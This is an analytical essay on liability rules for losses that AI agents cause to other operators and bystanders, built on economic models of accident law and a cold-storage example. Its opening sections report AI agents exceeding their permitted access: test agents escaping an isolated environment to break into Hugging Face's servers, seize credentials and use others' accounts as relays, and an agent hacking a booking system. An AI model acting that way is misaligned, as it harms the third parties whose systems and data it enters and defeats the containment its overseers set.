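# Liability rules for harms that one operator's AI agent causes to another operator

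## Agents, operators, bystanders and the liability rules that could apply

Liability is a legal duty to pay for someone else's loss. Liability rules determine when that duty arises, who owes it and how much it covers. Courts have long applied such rules to people, companies, ships and cars, and now have to apply them to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, with little or no human approval of each step. It can delete files, place orders or break into a computer system, but it owns nothing, so it cannot pay for the damage. The loss may fall on the operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent and for whom it acts, or on the developer, the firm that builds the model or agent that operators use. If neither has to pay, the loss stays with the victim. The victim may be another operator with its own agent, or a bystander, who deployed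 no agent in the interaction and has no contract with those who did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and operator, since it had built the models and set the agents' task. The task was a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that the agents broke in to get the solutions. According to a complaint California later filed, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

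According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened five customer datasets, although Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events, but gives no costs.

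Others suffered smaller intrusions. OpenAI's agents got into four accounts on four other online services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also set up a base on an unsecured endpoint belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI was itself a victim, since the agents read 956 secrets stored on its systems. It spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that this time was worth $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's cost is no guide to Hugging Face's loss, and it may not even be extra spending, because OpenAI may have drawn the computing power from its existing research budget.

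Both companies had taken precautions. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment with restricted network access, but it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure the most its models could do. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI said its own security team found the July attack, but Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

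Hugging Face's access restrictions kept the agents out of its main production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* corrects OpenAI's first account on this point. Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection system also flagged the intrusion. But the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards closed a weakness in its data processing and changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face could evidently have done more to limit the incident, although OpenAI was far better placed to prevent it.

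Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made two public demands of OpenAI instead of suing, which The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes. He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, which would also be central evidence if anyone had to prove fault. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by late July.

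In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and the non-profit seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

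California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, return any money it improperly obtained, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither lawsuit asks for damages to cover Hugging Face's loss.

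### Three patterns of harm

In a hypothetical cold-storage building, a fish wholesaler, an ice-cream maker and a florist each rent a room. The wholesaler and the ice-cream maker both use AI agents that can adjust the building's cooling through an online control panel. The florist has no agent, and her only contract is with the landlord.

One operator's agent may harm another operator. For example, a wholesaler tells its agent to cut the electricity bill, and the agent switches off the unit that cools an ice-cream maker's room, melting $100,000 of ice cream. The ice-cream maker's agent is recording the temperature in that room, so the ice-cream maker has some chance of catching the problem.

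An agent may instead harm a bystander. Suppose the wholesaler's agent switches off the unit that cools the florist's room, and the florist, who had no access to the controls, loses $100,000 of flowers.

Two operators' agents may also harm a bystander together. Overnight, the wholesaler's agent halves the cooling in the florist's room to save power, and the ice-cream maker's agent diverts the other half to its own stock. The flowers would have survived either change alone, but the two together destroy them.

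Real incidents don't fit these categories neatly. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to harm between operators, because Hugging Face was running its own AI to detect intruders and OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the attack. Yet those agents were defending Hugging Face's own systems and posed no threat to OpenAI's. Hugging Face's customers had a contract with Hugging Face but no control over either company's precautions. The Modal customer is even harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents misused its endpoint but its failure to secure that endpoint helped them. The employees affected by the other incidents that California cites are clearer bystanders. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents reached records containing their names, birth dates and addresses.

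A single act can also injure people in different positions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the studio's booking system and bumped another customer from the class. If the studio had been using an agent to manage its bookings, the hack would have injured both an operator (the studio) and a bystander (the customer).

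### How the rules assign and divide a loss

Under negligence, or fault liability, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, which is the level of precaution a court requires. In economic models, due care is the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

Suppose the wholesaler could require an employee to approve any change its agent makes outside its own room. This step costs $2,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of destroying the florist's $100,000 stock from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the step, the expected harm is $5,000 a year. With it, the expected harm is $1,000, for a total of $3,000 including the cost of the step. Due care therefore includes the step. If the flowers died, the wholesaler would owe the florist $100,000 if it had skipped the step and nothing if it had taken due care.

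Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The florist would collect $100,000 in either case. The wholesaler would still find the approval step worthwhile, because its expected yearly bill would be $3,000 with the step and $5,000 without it. In this example, both rules lead to the same precaution if the court sets due care correctly. They differ in who bears the losses from accidents that careful operators still cause, and in what the florist has to prove.

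The choice between negligence and strict liability would matter a good deal in a claim by Hugging Face. Under negligence, the warnings of May and June would be central, as would California's contention that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Security researchers have disputed Delangue's description of the attack as autonomous, blaming OpenAI's apparent failure to configure its test environment properly. The Next Web treats that disagreement as decisive for what OpenAI owes. It could be decisive under negligence, because a court could find that misconfiguring a test environment was careless. Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe compensation whichever account is correct.

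Under California's AB 316, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. This does not by itself make the company strictly liable, because a claimant still needs a legal ground for making it pay. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as socially useful would probably not hold its makers strictly liable as the law now stands. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard to do while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is. Legislators could choose a different rule for developers, and some have proposed new duties.

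Comparative fault divides a loss among parties in proportion to their fault. In the melted ice cream example, the ice-cream maker's agent recorded the rising temperature, but the firm had not set an alarm to wake anyone at night. If a court put 70 per cent of the fault on the wholesaler and 30 per cent on the ice-cream maker, the ice-cream maker would recover $70,000 of its $100,000 loss. A legal system can combine this division with strict liability as well as with negligence. Under strict liability, the wholesaler would owe compensation even if it had been careful, but the amount would be reduced for the ice-cream maker's own carelessness. The florist would rarely face such a reduction, since she had no controls to operate and no agent to supervise.

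When several wrongdoers harm one victim, another rule determines how much she can collect from each. Suppose the two agents together destroy the florist's flowers, a $100,000 loss, and a court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the wholesaler and 40 per cent to the ice-cream maker. Under several liability, each owes the florist only its own share. She must collect $60,000 from the wholesaler and $40,000 from the ice-cream maker, and if the ice-cream maker is bankrupt, she loses that $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from the wholesaler. The wholesaler may then seek $40,000 from the ice-cream maker, but if the ice-cream maker cannot pay, the wholesaler bears that loss instead of the florist.

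According to Axios, those who might have to pay for harm caused by an AI agent include the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Under several liability, the victim would have to pursue each party for its share. Under joint and several liability, the victim could seek the full amount from the party most able to pay, even if that party played a small part.

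### What liability is meant to do

Lawyers and economists give liability three main purposes. It can deter harm by making carelessness expensive, compensate victims, and repair a wrong by requiring the person who committed it to make good the victim's loss. Philosophers call the third purpose corrective justice.

These aims often lead to the same judgment. A wholesaler that carelessly destroys a florist's stock should pay on any of the three views. The views lead to different judgments when the wholesaler has taken due care and the flowers die anyway. Someone who puts compensation first will prefer strict liability, because the florist has lost just as much as she would have through carelessness. Someone who thinks that only careless conduct wrongs another person will prefer negligence, which leaves her with the loss. On the figures above, the wholesaler adopts the approval step under both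 rules, so a supporter of deterrence would have to compare their other effects, such as how much work the wholesaler gives its agent.

The aims also conflict in the ice-cream maker's claim. Paying it the full $100,000 would compensate it completely but leave it little reason to buy an alarm. If it had insured its stock, it would not need the wholesaler's money, but letting the wholesaler off would weaken the wholesaler's reason to supervise its agent. The aims conflict again when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Joint and several liability protects the florist's compensation in that case, but it makes the other wrongdoer pay for more than its own share of the wrong.

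The responses to the Hugging Face incident show that a measure can serve one of these purposes and not another. California's penalties could deter OpenAI without reimbursing Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers. The non-profit's proposed court order is meant only to prevent another break-in. Delangue's $100 million would pay for defences across a community, and he did not present it as the amount his company lost.

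Should an operator harmed by another operator's agent recover under the same rule as a bystander? The florist, a bystander, and the ice-cream maker, an operator, can each lose $100,000 when the wholesaler's agent switches off a cooling unit. The ice-cream maker may deserve a weaker claim because it could have set an alarm, its own agent can reach the wholesaler's cooling just as easily, and the two firms could have agreed beforehand who would pay. But a wholesaler that owes less to other operators has less reason to keep its agent away from their cooling.

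## How liability affects care when both sides can prevent the harm

Care is two-sided when both the injurer and the victim can reduce the risk of an accident, as the wholesaler and the ice-cream maker can in the cold-storage building. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to AI agents and warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing at stake encourages that party to spend too little on prevention.

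Some liability rules avoid this problem. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) presented the first formal economic model of accident law and proved that several familiar rules lead both injurer and victim to take the best level of care. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner had already compared rules using numerical examples, but according to *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), neither recognised that the result holds in general. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) extended the model so that each party chooses how much to engage in the risky activity as well as how much care to take.

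### The model and a worked example

Let x be the amount the injurer spends on care, y the amount the victim spends, L the victim's loss, and p(x, y) the chance of an accident, which falls as either party spends more. The best levels of care minimise

x + y + p(x, y)L,

which is the cost of both parties' precautions plus the expected loss. At the minimum, one more dollar of care from either party would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. Some accidents still happen at that point, because preventing them would cost more than it saves. AI agents fit this description. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that errors are unavoidable in any AI system that people use often enough, and that small gains in accuracy require drastically more data and time.

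Suppose the wholesaler's agent might switch off the ice-cream maker's cooling and melt $100,000 of stock. The wholesaler can spend $4,000 a year to test its agent's commands on a simulated copy of the building before they reach the real controls. The ice-cream maker can spend $3,000 a year on a night alarm and someone on call to answer it. The example assumes that only the ice-cream maker can lose anything, because accidents in which both parties lose raise a separate problem.

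| Who takes care | Cost of care | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 15% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Wholesaler only | $4,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Ice-cream maker only | $3,000 | 11% | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Both | $7,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $12,000 |

The total is lowest when both take care. The alarm cuts the expected loss by $5,000 if the wholesaler tests its agent and by $4,000 if it doesn't. The alarm may help more after testing because testing catches the abrupt shutdowns, which would melt the stock before anyone could answer an alarm, and leaves the slower failures, which someone can respond to in time.

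### What each rule leads the parties to do

With no liability, the wholesaler gains nothing by spending $4,000 on tests, so it doesn't run them. The ice-cream maker bears its own losses and buys the alarm, because that lowers its expected cost from $15,000 to $14,000, which is also the total for the two firms.

Strict liability without any defence has the opposite effect. The wholesaler now tests its agent, because its expected cost is $14,000 with tests and $15,000 without them. The ice-cream maker gets its $100,000 back whether or not it has an alarm, so it does not spend the $3,000 on one. The total expected cost is again $14,000. This result depends on full compensation. If the court's award left out part of the loss, such as customers who never came back, the ice-cream maker would still have some reason to take care.

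A negligence rule leads both parties to take care. If the court treats testing as due care, the wholesaler runs the tests, because it can spend $4,000 on them and owe nothing, or skip them and expect to pay at least $11,000. The ice-cream maker can work out that a careful wholesaler will owe it nothing, so it buys the alarm, which lowers its total expected cost from $10,000 to $8,000. The two parties' combined expected cost is $12,000.

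Many legal systems also examine the victim's conduct. Under the defence of contributory negligence, a victim who took less than due care recovers nothing. Adding this defence to negligence changes neither party's behaviour in the example, because the ice-cream maker already expects to bear the loss. Comparative fault leads to the same outcome. It divides the loss only if both parties are careless, and they wouldn't both stay careless. They would share an expected loss of $15,000, while their two precautions together cost $7,000, so at least one party's share would exceed the cost of its own precaution. That party would do better to take care and leave the whole loss to the other.

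Strict liability also works if the law combines it with a contributory-negligence defence. The ice-cream maker can spend $3,000 on the alarm and be sure of compensation, or go without and bear an expected loss of $10,000, so it buys the alarm. The wholesaler then has to pay for any loss that still occurs, and it runs the tests because they lower its expected cost from $11,000 to $9,000. If the court reduced a careless victim's award instead of denying it, the reduction would have to exceed 30 per cent to make the alarm worth buying, because a smaller one would cost the ice-cream maker less than $3,000 a year on average.

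| Rule | Who takes care | Wholesaler's expected cost | Ice-cream maker's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Ice-cream maker | $0 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Strict liability, no defence | Wholesaler | $14,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| Negligence or comparative fault | Both | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | Both | $9,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

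The rules that reach $12,000 differ in who bears the remaining expected loss of $5,000. Under negligence and comparative fault the ice-cream maker bears it, and under strict liability with the defence the wholesaler does. This affects how much business each chooses to do, but not how carefully either acts.

### Activity levels

A party's activity level is how much of a risky activity it does, as distinct from how carefully it does it. For an operator, this could be the number of tasks it gives its agents, the hours they run or the number of copies it starts. In the Hugging Face incident, running some 700 agents was a matter of activity level, while switching off the filters that block high-risk hacking was a matter of care.

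Suppose the wholesaler is deciding whether to let its agent manage the cooling, which would save $6,000 a year in electricity. The ice-cream maker has already paid for its alarm, so the remaining costs are $4,000 for testing and $5,000 in expected melted stock. The total cost to society is $9,000, which is more than the saving. Under negligence, the wholesaler owes nothing for melted ice cream if it has tested the agent, so it compares the $6,000 saving with only the $4,000 for testing and goes ahead. Under strict liability with the contributory-negligence defence, it would bear the full $9,000 and would not give the agent the job.

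The same reasoning applies to how many times a party does something. Shavell's 2002 study gives an example where an injurer gains 40 from doing an activity once, 60 from doing it twice and 69 from doing it three times. Each time costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm to others. The injurer should stop at two, because the third time adds only 9 in benefit and costs 13. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care isn't liable for the harm, so it does the activity a third time to gain 9 at a cost of 3.

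When the injurer is a business, the effect reaches its customers through prices. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make and 2 in care, and still causes 3 in expected harm to strangers. In a competitive market, it sells for 12 under negligence and 15 under strict liability. A customer who values the product at 13 buys it only under negligence, even though its total cost to society is 15. A company that sells the services of AI agents would be in the same position if it took due care and its agents still harmed outsiders.

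Activity may matter more for agents than for many older technologies, because an additional task can take very little of anyone's time. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users. A driver has to spend time on every trip, while someone with a scheduled agent may not notice how often it runs.

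Strict liability has a matching weakness on the victim's side. Suppose this time that the wholesaler's tests are already paid for, and that the ice-cream maker could earn $6,000 by keeping extra stock in the building. Doing so would require a $3,000 alarm and add $5,000 in expected losses. The total cost to society would be $8,000, which exceeds the earnings, so the ice-cream maker should keep the stock elsewhere. But under strict liability with the defence, it pays only for the alarm and expects compensation for the losses, so it keeps the stock in the building. Under negligence, it would bear the whole $8,000 and keep the stock elsewhere.

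### Why no liability rule controls both activity levels

Shavell's 1980 article proves that no liability rule can lead both parties to choose the right level of activity if courts consider only the loss and how careful each party was. To see why, suppose the wholesaler runs m tasks and the ice-cream maker stores n batches. The expected loss is mnℓ, where ℓ is the expected loss for each combination of a task and a batch when both parties take the best care. A liability rule makes the wholesaler pay the ice-cream maker an expected mnq, where q depends on how careful they were.

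The wholesaler will choose the right number of tasks only if it pays for all the harm that each additional task causes, so q must equal ℓ. The ice-cream maker bears the rest of the loss, ℓ − q per combination. It will choose the right number of batches only if it bears the whole loss, so q must be zero. Both conditions can't hold unless accidents are harmless. In the example, each party would have to bear the full $5,000, but any damages the wholesaler pays reduce the ice-cream maker's loss by the same amount.

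The law can avoid this limit by making injurers pay the state instead of the victim. Shavell's 2002 study suggests a fine equal to the harm, with victims bearing their own losses. The wholesaler and the ice-cream maker would then each face the full $5,000. The 1980 article mentions a similar combination, in which courts apply negligence and the state taxes the injurer's activity. Both schemes leave the victim of a careful injurer without compensation, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks compensating victims is the main purpose of liability.

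A court could also try to judge activity directly by holding that a careful operator would not have run so many tasks. Shavell says courts rarely do this because they would have to find out how much the defendant had done and decide how much the activity was worth. An AI agent's logs may make it easier to find out how many tasks it ran, but they don't show whether the tasks were worth running. Shavell does allow for clear cases, in which an activity is very dangerous even with care and brings little benefit. A court could then find the defendant negligent for engaging in it even once. Likewise, an operator may be negligent for giving an agent a job that is very risky and has little value.

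Another partial remedy is to set due care higher than the level that would otherwise be best. The 1980 article shows that, when only the injurer can prevent accidents, a stricter standard can be worthwhile because it discourages the activity by making it more expensive. If a court demanded $7,000 of precautions from the wholesaler, the $6,000 job would no longer be profitable. However, the wholesaler would also have to spend the additional $3,000 on every job worth doing, even if it added little safety.

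*Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes holding careless operators and victims liable for accidents caused by their own negligence, and making the manufacturer pay for the remaining loss, when both took due care. In the cold-storage example, the developer of the wholesaler's agent would pay the expected $5,000 and would probably add it to the agent's price. The wholesaler would then face costs of $9,000 for a $6,000 job and turn it down. The paper argues that the rule will lead both operators and victims to use robots at the right level. That is plausible for a victim who buys the same robots and pays the higher price. But an ice-cream maker that uses no agent from that developer would receive compensation without paying the higher price, so it would still have reason to store too much ice cream.

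Since no rule of damages controls both parties' activity, a legislator has to decide whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell's 1980 article uses this to explain why common-law courts apply strict liability to keeping wild animals and to what they call ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting. These activities are distinctive and impose real risks, while the people in danger are mostly going about ordinary life. When two businesses connect their systems for profit, it is much less obvious whose activity the law should limit.

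### What counts as care for the victim of an AI agent

A business can protect itself against other people's agents by limiting what outsiders can reach, checking who sent a request and whether they had permission, capping the number of requests it accepts, and keeping backups. Hugging Face's access restrictions, for example, protected its main production database.

Backups reduce the size of a loss more than its likelihood. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of deleting a database worth $100,000, the expected loss is $10,000. A backup that lets the owner restore the data for $10,000 reduces the expected loss to $1,000, as would cutting the chance of deletion to 1 per cent. The model treats both kinds of precaution alike because it measures each by how much it lowers the expected loss.

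*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests how the law might divide these duties between the company that provides an agent and the online platform on which the agent acts. The provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope, and for ignoring a withdrawal of permission or a limit on the number of requests. The platform would be responsible for negligence in its basic authentication or the security of its interface, and for arbitrarily shutting out agents that hold valid credentials. A platform that blocks every agent avoids the harm they might cause, but it also loses the legitimate business they would have brought.

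The best-known economic test of negligence comes from a case about a victim's own carelessness, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. He applied this formula to a barge owner who had left no attendant on board (Feldman and Frost 1998, *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*). The barge sank after the defendants adjusted its mooring lines badly. Hand found that an attendant would have prevented the sinking, though not all the damage, and would have cost less than the expected loss from an accident. Someone who lets agents into a business system and leaves nobody to watch it could face a similar argument.

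A court can judge only the precautions it can observe. It can establish whether a company kept a backup or required a password, but it may struggle to find out how attentively employees read their alerts each day. According to Shavell's 2002 study, a victim under strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence has to meet the standard that courts can check, but has no reason to do more, because the injurer will then pay for any accident. Under negligence, the injurer likewise has no reason to take precautions that courts can't check, such as having staff examine test results thoroughly. The choice between these rules therefore depends partly on whose hidden precautions matter more.

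### Victims who can do little

The florist in the cold-storage building, by contrast, would gain nothing from an alarm if she could neither restore the cooling nor move her flowers in time. Economists call an accident unilateral when only the injurer can do much to prevent it. The victim's care then drops out of the formula, and the task is to minimise x + p(x)L.

If the florist faces the same risks as the ice-cream maker without an alarm, her expected loss is $15,000 when the wholesaler skips its tests and $10,000 when it runs them. Strict liability leads the wholesaler to test its agent, and the florist has no useful precaution to neglect. It also makes the wholesaler consider the full $14,000 cost of the job, $4,000 for tests and $10,000 in expected harm, so it would turn down a job worth $6,000. Under negligence, the wholesaler would again consider only the $4,000 for tests. It would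 ignore $10,000 of expected harm to the florist, twice what it ignored when the victim had an alarm. Shavell's 1980 article proves more generally that strict liability leads the injurer to the best levels of both care and activity in unilateral accidents, while negligence does not.

Almost any victim could do something to prevent an accident. The article gives the example of a patient who might hire a second surgeon to watch the first. It still treats such accidents as unilateral, because the precaution would cost far too much to be worthwhile. By that test, a victim's care matters when the victim could take a worthwhile precaution, whether or not it runs an agent. The Modal customer whose unsecured endpoint OpenAI's agents used may have had no agent of its own involved, but it could presumably have secured the endpoint at little expense. An operator whose agent only writes its newsletters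 might be as unable as the florist to prevent the harm when someone else's agent switches off its cooling.

### Where the assumptions can fail

These results assume that courts know what due care is. To set it for one party, a court has to consider what the other party could have done. Feldman and Frost illustrate this with accidents that either party could prevent completely. Suppose the expected loss is $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $30 or the victim for $25. Only the victim should act, since a second precaution would be wasted. But a court that looks only at the injurer will find it negligent for not spending $30 to avoid a $100 loss. To avoid liability, the injurer will spend the $30, and the victim will do nothing. A contributory-negligence defence corrects this error but creates another when the injurer has the cheaper precaution, because the victim will then take the more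 expensive one to avoid losing its claim. A court can avoid both errors by asking which precautions would have been best for the two parties together.

Uncertainty about the standard tends to make people too careful. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer can take no care, spend 3 on moderate care or spend 5 on high care, and the expected losses are 15, 10 and 9. Moderate care is best because it has the lowest total cost, 13. But suppose courts misjudge care by one level a third of the time in either direction, and by two levels 5 per cent of the time. Moderate care then costs the injurer 6.3 on average, including the damages it pays by mistake. High care costs it 5.45, so the injurer chooses that instead, and the total cost rises to 14.

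Shavell expects a similar reaction from people who operate machines that occasionally behave erratically, as many AI agents do. If a court judges an operator by a single erratic episode, the operator may be held liable even if its safeguards were sensible. Such mistakes bring negligence closer to strict liability and give operators some reason to run fewer tasks. Operators have little to guide them on how courts will assess an agent's conduct. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026 to make English law more predictable in an area where relatively few cases had reached the courts.

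A standard that everyone knows is wrong has different effects. If courts never required testing, the wholesaler would skip it and the total cost would return to $14,000. If they demanded too much, the wholesaler could instead run its ordinary tests and pay for any remaining losses. With the contributory-negligence defence in place, the ice-cream maker would keep its alarm, so the wholesaler's expected cost would be $9,000. The wholesaler would therefore meet the standard only if doing so cost no more than $9,000, and would otherwise behave as it would under strict liability.

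The parties also need to understand the risk. In the example, neither has to know whether the other is careful, because each precaution is worth its cost to whoever bears the loss either way. But each needs a reasonable idea of what an agent might do, and Herbosch notes that an AI agent's outputs are hard to predict and often hard to explain. When nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, supervising it may mean only checking its results. An outside business will usually know even less about the agent than its operator does.

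This ignorance matters less under some rules than others. Suppose the ice-cream maker underestimates the danger and thinks that an alarm would reduce the yearly chance of a loss from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Under negligence, it would not buy one, because it would expect to spend $3,000 to save $2,000. Under strict liability with the contributory-negligence defence, it would buy the alarm if it knew that courts required one, because $3,000 is less than the $4,000 loss it would expect to bear without one. The threat of losing the whole claim can lead a victim to take care even if it moderately underestimates the risk, but not if it believes the danger is negligible.

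Finally, liability encourages care only if operators expect to have to pay. A victim can't sue an operator it can't identify, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats tying agents to the people behind them as the first step towards holding those people accountable. As Lawfare observes, a company about to launch an AI agent may decide against spending more on safety if it expects liability claims to cost less than the precautions. The same can happen when an operator has few assets. A wholesaler worth only $30,000 would skip the $4,000 tests even under a negligence rule, because an 11 per cent chance of losing everything would cost it just $3,300 on average.

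## Why strict liability can cancel out when both sides suffer losses

In the examples so far, one party causes the loss and the other suffers it. In a collision between two cars, each party usually harms the other and suffers harm itself. The same can happen to two operators whose AI agents corrupt each other's data. When an accident causes losses on both sides, strict liability can leave both parties with the same incentives as no liability.

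Diamond (1974), in *Single Activity Accidents*, modelled accidents between people engaged in the same activity, such as driving, but focused on care under negligence. Arlen (1990), in *Reconsidering Efficient Tort Rules for Personal Injury*, argued that economists should revise their basic model of accident law because most accidents that lead to legal claims involve people who endanger each other. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020), credits both with noticing that strict liability cancels out, and applies the idea to a future of self-driving cars.

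The users of these cars decide how safe a car to buy and how far to travel, but they do not control the driving. Operators of AI agents are in a similar position when they choose an agent and decide how much work to give it without approving each step.

### Shavell's model of colliding cars

In the model, every accident involves two cars, and the users are strangers who make their decisions separately. Users A and B each lose $25,000 in a collision, so the loss to society is $50,000. Shavell calls each occasion when the two cars come close enough to collide an encounter. The number of collisions depends on the number of encounters, which rises in proportion to each user's mileage, and on the chance of a collision in each encounter, which falls when either user buys a safer car.

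Suppose A travels 10,000 miles a year and B travels 15,000. Their cars have 50 encounters, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision, so they average 0.15 collisions a year. This rate is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A could reduce the chance to 0.25 per cent by buying a $31,000 car instead of a $30,000 one. The safer car would prevent 0.025 collisions and save society $1,250, which is more than the extra $1,000 it costs, so A should buy it. But with no liability, A bears only A's own losses. A won't buy the safer car because it would save A only $625.

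A also travels too much. Driving the $30,000 car another 1,000 miles would cause five more encounters and 0.015 more collisions, which would cost society $750. A would bear only $375 of that, so A would make the trips if they were worth $500 to A, even though they would cost society more.

These choices follow a general condition. Let x be what a user spends on safety and y the user's mileage, and let X and Y be the safety spending and mileage of another user. The expected number of collisions between them is kyYq(x, X), where q is the chance of a collision in an encounter and k is a constant that converts mileage into encounters. If each party loses h in a collision, the best choice of x minimises

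x + kyYq(x, X) × 2h.

The factor of 2 appears because every collision that costs the user h also costs the other party h. At the best level of safety, one more dollar reduces the expected losses of the two parties by exactly a dollar:

kyY × (fall in q from one more dollar of safety) × 2h = 1.

With no liability, the user instead minimises x + kyYq(x, X)h, and stops spending on safety when one more dollar would save only a dollar of the user's own losses. That dollar would still save society two dollars, so each user spends too little on safety, given what everyone else is doing. Cars may not end up less safe than they should be, though, because people who travel too much have more encounters and so more reason to buy a safe car.

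### How the payments cancel

Strict liability makes A pay for the harm to B, but it also makes B pay for the harm to A. After a collision, A receives $25,000 for A's own loss and pays $25,000 for B's. A ends up $25,000 worse off, which is what the collision would have cost A with no liability. The safer car therefore still saves A only $625, and A still turns it down.

Each user owes the other full compensation because the collision would not have happened without both cars. Shavell allows no defence based on fault, since neither user was driving. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, reports the same result for any two people who would suffer equal injuries in an accident.

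Larger or smaller awards would not help, because they would cancel in the same way. If courts doubled the damages, A would pay $50,000 and receive $50,000, and would still be $25,000 worse off. B receives whatever A pays, so their final costs always add up to $50,000. They cannot both bear the full $50,000 unless they pay some of the money to a third party.

### When one side loses more

The cancellation is exact only if the losses are equal. Suppose A would lose LA in an accident and B would lose LB. With no liability, A bears LA. Under strict liability, A is compensated for LA and pays LB, so it bears LB. Either amount is less than society's total loss, LA + LB, unless one of the losses is zero.

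The two tenants of the cold-storage building could face losses of this kind. Suppose their agents both book delivery slots in the building's online calendar and copy the bookings into their own firms' records. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that their updates clash and corrupt both sets of records, which would cost each firm $40,000 in missed deliveries and repairs. The wholesaler can reduce that chance to 5 per cent by paying $3,000 a year for software that checks its agent's updates before they reach the calendar.

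The check would save society $4,000, so the wholesaler should buy it. But the wholesaler itself would save only $2,000 under either rule, which is not enough to make it buy the check. With no liability, the saving comes from its own expected losses, and under strict liability it comes from its expected payments to the ice-cream maker.

The next table keeps the total loss at $80,000 but changes how much of it falls on each firm.

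| Wholesaler's loss | Ice-cream maker's loss | Wholesaler's saving from the check, no liability | Wholesaler's saving from the check, strict liability | Society's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| $10,000 | $70,000 | $500 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| $0 | $80,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

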